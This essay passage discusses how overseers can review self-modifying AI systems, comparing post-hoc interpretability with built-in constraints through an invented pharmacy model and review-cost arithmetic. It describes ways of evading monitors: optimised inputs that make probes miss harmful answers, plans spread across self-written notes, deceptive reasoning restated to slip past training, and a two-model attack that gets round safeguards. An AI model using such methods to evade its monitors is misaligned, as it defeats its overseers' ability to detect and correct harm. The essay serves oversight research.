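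Running the test on a language model should be feasible. SEAL already fine-tunes a copy of a model on new material and tests what it learned, which takes less than a minute per edit. It is harder to choose corrections that resemble the ones people will eventually need. A model might easily learn a rule about an invented medicine but still be hard to train out of a habit that thousands of its own training examples have reinforced. The pharmacy could also test this by trying to reverse a harmless habit, such as always recommending the same brand first.

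A model that is easy to correct may also be easy to corrupt with bad training examples. If it can learn a warning from 200 examples, 200 bad ones might be enough to remove it. A good result on this test is therefore a reason to tighten control over the sources of training examples, including the model itself.

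## Choosing between explanation after the fact and built-in constraints

An acceptance rule can be based on readings from post-hoc tools or on whether a constraint the developers built into the model still holds. Few organisations can check both thoroughly for every update, so overseers have to choose which to prioritise. Researchers disagree about which approach is more likely to work with the time, money and access that overseers have. Much of the disagreement is about how fast systems will change and how much an overseer needs to know about them.

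### Does interpretability assume that the structure stays the same?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of post-hoc interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts with known functions. Critics argue that it depends on two assumptions: that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's techniques to keep working, and that facts about this structure support reliable predictions about safety. A self-modifying system could violate both assumptions.

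A change outside the network can make a probe miss what it was built to detect. Suppose a pharmacy has a probe that detects when its model is planning to recommend a particular brand. If the developers later let the model write notes to itself, it could spread the plan over several notes, and no single internal state would contain enough of the plan to trigger the probe. An overseer could still read the notes, so this is a reason to monitor the whole system rather than give up on probes.

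Explaining a system after the fact takes more work when its architecture is new. Researchers had developed tools for recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, but those tools lost much of their value when the transformer replaced that design. In 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that Mamba, a newer recurrent design, does a calculation mathematically equivalent to a form of the transformer's attention, but they still had to adapt the transformer tools before using them on Mamba. The example supports both critics and defenders of after-the-fact explanation, because the tools carried over, but only after skilled people had worked out how to adapt them.

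The general architecture has been stable so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) notes that all current frontier models still use the transformer. Individual probes and SAEs go out of date much sooner, but overseers can usually refit them. The methods for building them have therefore lasted much longer than any particular probe or SAE, and would be at risk only if systems changed their architecture faster than people could adapt the methods.

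The assumption that structure predicts behaviour has less support. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues attacked several kinds of monitor that read a model's internal states, including probes and SAEs. They optimised additions to the model's input so that it would give harmful answers while its internal states looked harmless. The monitors caught almost none of these attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers then repeatedly retrained a monitor on the attacks so far, and a new attack defeated it more than 70 times in a row. Evidently a model can represent the same harmful request in a great many ways.

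These attackers could optimise directly against the monitor. A self-modifying system can do this only if someone gives it access to the monitor's scores, so the result is a better argument for preventing the system from accessing monitors than for abandoning them.

Networks can also compensate for damage. McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed layers from a language model with 7 billion weights and found that later layers typically restored about 70% of the original output. An overseer who disables a component and sees little change might wrongly conclude that the component doesn't matter. Such compensation is a problem for built-in constraints too, since a network that can work around a missing layer may also work around a blocked one.

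### Systems that change faster than people can study them

In *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, Cannell (2021) predicted that AI systems would soon redesign their own architecture and learning methods. The prediction extends a historical pattern. Researchers once hand-designed the features that computer vision systems looked for, until networks that learned their own features did better. AlphaGo Zero later learned Go from scratch, without human games, and surpassed its predecessors. Cannell expected learned designs to replace human-designed architectures too, and listed "Interpretability will fail" among the consequences.

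In the discussion under the post, Cannell reduced the case to three premises:

1. The complexity of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate.
2. The cost of interpreting a system rises with its complexity, probably exponentially as long as people do the work.
3. Developers' willingness to pay for interpretability won't change much.

If all three hold, systems will eventually evolve faster than people can understand them. Cannell thought this might be a decade or more away, but not a century. He was more cautious in the discussion than in the original list, saying that the post explored something of a worst case and that interpretability would be promising if systems ended up resembling the brain.

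Quintin Pope replied that self-optimising systems might be easier to interpret than current ones. Brains have regions that specialise in functions such as vision and hearing, and a network free to reorganise itself might develop specialised regions too. Pope also doubted that architectures would keep changing radically, since brains differ so little between species that an expert on human brains can readily study squirrels. Finally, the parts of a network have to be able to use one another's signals, and some parts turn internal states into words. Overseers might therefore use the network's own output step to translate states from anywhere inside it, as the logit lens does.

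Cannell answered that readable inputs and outputs don't make a system's internal workings readable. Computers from the 1950s and modern ones both take in and produce things people can understand, but the modern ones are much harder to understand in depth.

Later evidence partly supports Pope's argument. The logit lens often works, but a lens that corrects for the later layers did much better at finding hidden backdoors, so the middle layers of a network don't simply represent information the way its output does. Specialisation hasn't automatically made networks readable either, since developers usually train the routers in modular networks to spread work evenly rather than divide it by subject. However, people designed the architectures behind both results, and a system that designed its own might turn out differently.

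Cannell's premises have also held up unevenly. Halfway through the decade, the predicted change of architecture hasn't happened at the frontier, but the amount of work to review has grown very quickly. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the amount of code still matters for oversight because someone or something has to check it. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude's output.

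### Can detection work in the long run?

Another objection is that advanced AI systems may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without simulating every moment in between. Some researchers argue that advanced AI systems will be irreducible because they interact with complicated surroundings, much as species do in an ecosystem. If they are right, even a perfect reading of tonight's weights wouldn't show how the pharmacy's model will behave after a year of learning from its customers.

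One reply is that predictability comes in degrees, so sorting systems into reducible and irreducible ones is more misleading than useful. Another is that a prediction can be likely to be correct without being guaranteed. An overseer may also need only a coarse fact, such as whether the system is trying to deceive people, which might take little computation to extract even if the system's exact behaviour is unpredictable.

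General impossibility results sometimes don't matter in practice. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, for instance, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, but some methods are far better than others on the problems people have.

Defenders of the objection respond that this test is too easy. A method might catch the few kinds of misbehaviour that people can already imagine but miss others that emerge as a system keeps learning and modifying itself. Some harms might also arise from interactions between the system and its surroundings, and the model's internal states wouldn't reveal those.

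This is a good argument against any claim that one inspection makes a self-modifying system permanently safe. It is much weaker against repeated inspection, because each prediction has to hold only until the next check. The pharmacy can inspect the model again tomorrow, restore yesterday's version and correct most of the mistakes. The argument is much more worrying for a system that could cause irreversible harm between checks or interfere with them.

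Developers who choose built-in constraints also face the difficulty of predicting which ones will matter next year. People who find this argument convincing tend to favour simple measures that need few predictions, such as limiting the actions a system can take.

### How much of a model needs explaining?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that asking for a complete explanation of an advanced model that a person can also hold in mind is close to a contradiction. The model's weights take up terabytes, but such an explanation may have to fit in a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. A summary must therefore leave out unusual cases, which is where risks often arise.

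The article also gives evidence from 2023, when DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, handled one kind of task. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The delay alone would be a serious problem for a model that retrains itself every night, because a three-month analysis would describe a version about 90 updates old.

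But this criticism is aimed at complete, bottom-up explanation. AI Frontiers recommends instead studying patterns across many neurons and using them to monitor and change a model's behaviour. Those methods also explain a model after training, so someone could accept the whole argument and still rely on probes. The article's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is also hard to reconcile with later results, such as the recovery of traces of about a third of a model's 52 hidden beliefs.

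*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* adds that understanding systems more deeply tends to produce tools whose form nobody expected. This is plausible, but an overseer who has to decide about an update now must rely on existing tools.

### The case against built-in constraints

Built-in constraints can make a model less capable or more expensive, which Gao, Meng and colleagues call an "alignment tax". A company that uses such constraints may lose customers to one that doesn't. The size of the tax depends heavily on the design. Keeping a short list of words readable had almost no such effect on a small model, while weight sparsity made models far more expensive to train and run. No company is likely to pay that much for a readable general-purpose model unless the law or its customers require it.

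In some markets, developers have a commercial reason to build models that people can understand. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which prevents them from using models nobody can explain. Such a lender is better off with a readable model, even if it is slightly weaker. Pope suggested that developers could also benefit commercially from training a large model to be easy for smaller models to learn from, because they could then copy its abilities into a cheaper product more easily. The large model's internal states may become clearer to people as well. Cannell doubted that efficiency would automatically bring readability, because the two probably require different degrees of sparsity.

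A self-modifying system that selects for high scores may discard a constraint that lowers its score, even if its owner had accepted that tradeoff. Developers can prevent this by rejecting any version that lacks the constraint, however well it scores.

Developers also usually need to know beforehand what to constrain, as with RECAP's list of words. Even when they do, harm can come from combining parts that are each acceptable. In 2024, Jones and colleagues described how an attacker could use two models to get vulnerable code without breaking the safeguards of either. A well-protected model solved the difficult subtasks, which looked harmless, and a weaker one did the simple harmful ones. A constraint inside each model wouldn't have prevented this.

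Even a constraint on the right property may not hold. In one thought experiment, training suppresses an AI system's deceptive thoughts as they form. The system later restates its problem in abstract terms, solves it, and applies the solution without having a thought that the training would detect as deceptive. No experiment has shown a system doing this on its own, but training can get around a blocked direction or shift a model's states so that a frozen probe no longer detects them, which are simpler versions of the same problem.

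Cannell predicted more broadly that architectural constraints will fail because human-designed architecture will fail. If a system replaces its layers with something better, any limits built into those layers disappear with them. This follows if the system is free to choose its own architecture, but people can withhold that freedom. A rule enforced by a separate program also doesn't depend on the network's layout. For example, an acceptance rule can limit the capacity of any new design, provided someone can calculate that capacity.

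Cannell's two predictions also both follow from an unrestricted change of architecture, which would remove a built-in constraint and make the existing probes useless. The scenario therefore gives no reason to prefer one approach to the other. Cannell thought that control over the system's initial objective, computing power and training data would remain. Of these, Cannell thought data was the most neglected, and that controlling it was probably a better compromise between capability and safety than restricting computing power. The pharmacy can already choose which leaflets its model learns from, whatever the model's architecture.

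### Interpretability as one signal among several

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. According to MATS's profile *Neel Nanda*, he has become more pessimistic about ambitious reverse-engineering since mid-2024 and more optimistic about practical uses. One reason for the pessimism is that proving a negative is very hard. Finding a mechanism for deception would be strong evidence of a problem, but failing to find one might only mean that the tools missed it.

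Nanda now argues for a portfolio of imperfect methods, and told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that probes are a "really boring technique" that works. A probe that takes little compute could check every answer and pass suspicious ones to a slower method, such as a second model that reads the first model's written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team, recommends trying the simplest methods first and designing complicated ones only when those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's research into whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

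How much a second method adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of harmful updates and a probe misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss

0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

If every update that gets past the tests also gets past the probe, the two together still miss 20%, the same as the tests alone. A mediocre probe that catches some of the updates the tests miss can therefore be more useful than a better probe that misses the same ones.

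Nanda also hopes that confidence in one system could carry over to the next generation, but adds "Or maybe not". For a system that modifies itself often, the doubt is justified. Suppose there is a 1% chance each night that a harmful change occurs and is approved. The chance that a year passes without one is 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 2.6%. A long series of approvals is therefore weak evidence that no harmful change has been made, even when each approval is fairly reliable.

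### Interpretability as an independent test

Amodei is more hopeful about what interpretability could become. The aim is a check-up for AI, something like an MRI scan, that is likely to find most serious problems, including dishonesty and a tendency to seek power. In 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to reach that point within five to ten years but feared that very powerful systems would arrive sooner.

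The essay recommends treating interpretability like a hidden test set, which developers should be very hesitant to train on. They should also avoid consulting it too often during a training run, since each decision based on it leaks a little information about the test into training.

This advice is hard to follow when a system modifies itself often. A company that examines a model before each major release may use the test a few times a year, while the pharmacy would use it 365 times. The pharmacy could adapt Goodfire's idea of separate tools for training and testing. It could use probes that need little compute for the nightly decision, then run a more thorough examination every few months and never feed those results back to the system.

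Amodei has since also proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it and partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold it back. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the second essay's principles for legislation, which include a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This directly answers Cannell, whose conclusion depends on how fast systems change relative to how fast people can study them. A speed limit works only if competitors also slow down or regulators make them.

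### Using each approach to check the other

Gao, Meng and colleagues see post-hoc explanation and built-in constraints as complementary. Post-hoc tools usually approximate what a model computes, so their explanations differ from the real computation. Changing a component directly gives better evidence about that component, but many such results are difficult to combine into an account of the whole model. Designs with separate modules or fewer connections should reduce both problems.

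Models built to be readable also need outside checks. A sparse network can still have units with no clear meaning, and a model designed to explain itself can give a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Gao, Meng and colleagues therefore suggest stress-testing such models with post-hoc tools.

For example, the pharmacy could change the number reserved for the patient's age group and see whether the recommended dose changes too. However, using both approaches takes more work than using one, and the work of reviewing frequent updates is already a problem.

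### What reviewing every update would take

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. A system makes 40 updates a day, and a specialist needs six hours to examine one properly:

40 × 6 = 240 reviewer-hours a day

That is 30 people working eight-hour days. If the company can afford only three reviewers, they can examine four updates a day, or one in ten. If they choose at random, any single harmful update has a 90% chance of going undetected, assuming reviewers recognise every harmful update they see. If they recognise only half, the chance rises to 95%.

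Random checks work better against recurring faults. If each update has a 10% chance of being reviewed and ten updates on different days have the same fault, the chance that reviewers examine at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. After 22 such updates, it reaches 90%. A company could reasonably use random checks to detect a persistent fault in how its system trains itself, but not to catch a single dangerous change.

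A reviewer can also save time by comparing the current version with the previous day's at the end of each day, which takes six hours if the combined change is no harder to examine than a single update. If something is wrong and the company has saved a copy after every update, the reviewer can check the copy from the middle of the day, see which half contains the fault, and repeat. Six further comparisons are enough to find one faulty update among 40, because 2⁶ = 64. The day's review then takes up to 42 hours, compared with 240 for reviewing every update separately.

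Reviewing the combined change at the end of the day works only if the fault is visible in that change and persists once it appears. A later update can obscure an earlier one, and several updates that look harmless can be harmful together, in which case no single update is to blame. The system would also have used each faulty version until the review.

### What automated review changes

Software can examine every update without creating a backlog, but it will miss some problems and raise false alarms. In a test on code rather than weights, Anthropic had Claude look back at changes to its codebase and found that automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

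Suppose a reviewer of weight updates did equally well and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless updates. With 40 updates a day, that is about two false alarms, which take people 12 hours to examine. If people also check a random tenth of all updates, they find one in ten of the harmful updates that the software missed:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/10) = 40%

| Policy in the invented example | Human hours a day | Chance of missing one harmful update |
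|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 240 | 0% |
| People review a random tenth | 24 | 90% |
| Software reviews everything; people check its alarms and a random tenth | about 36 | 60% |

The improvement is large for 12 extra hours, but 60% is still far too high for a system that could do serious harm. The false-alarm rate also matters, because if the software flagged 20% of harmless updates, people would need about 48 hours of work a day to check its alarms.

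Some post-hoc work requires automation even when the model never changes. Amodei mentions that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. A person who spent one minute on each would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Anthropic uses AI to label these features, and a company could also use AI to recheck the important ones after each update.

Automation therefore weakens Cannell's second premise, which assumes that people do the interpreting. Cannell made the same point in reply to Pope, arguing that for interpretability to scale, overseers would have to hand it to AI systems they already trust. But overseers need a reason to trust the reviewing model. If it is a copy of the system under review, it may miss the same problems. If it also modifies itself, someone has to review those updates too. Freezing the reviewing model avoids this, but it would eventually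 need replacing, like the frozen copy behind a reward probe.

Faster review also won't help if the same progress produces proportionately more updates. If an automated reviewer makes people ten times as productive, but the system goes from 40 updates a day to 400, the company can review only the same share of updates as before. It gains only if it limits updates to the number its reviewers can handle.

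### Conditions that favour each approach

The size and frequency of updates decide how much individual attention each one can get.

| Size of update | A few updates a year | Many updates a day |
|---|---|---|
| Small | People examine each one with post-hoc tools | Built-in limits apply to every update, and people review the combined change |
| Large, such as a new architecture | People refit their tools and examine the result as a new model | Neither approach is adequate, so people have to slow the system down |

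Built-in constraints suit small, frequent updates because a program can apply a limit thousands of times without waiting for a person. Explanation after the fact suits large, infrequent updates because people have time to adapt the explanation tools, and an old constraint may not fit the new design. When updates are both large and frequent, the tools and constraints can both stop working before anyone notices. Developers can then slow down by making fewer updates or by keeping new versions out of service until people have examined them.

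Access to training can determine which approach is possible, whatever updates the system makes. An outside auditor who can only run two versions of a model can't impose constraints and has to compare the versions' outputs. A customer who downloads an open-weights model can also use probes and sparse autoencoders, but would have to retrain the model to add most constraints. Developers who control the data, the objective and the update rule can use either approach, provided the system can't change them itself.

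The choice also depends on whether people can name the property they care about and supply correct labels for it. The pharmacy can do both for a child's age, so a built-in constraint with a regular probe test makes sense. But it can't label a dangerous habit that nobody has thought of, so to find one it needs methods that don't need a list of properties to look for, such as comparing versions, reviewing unexpected features and reading a sample of real answers.
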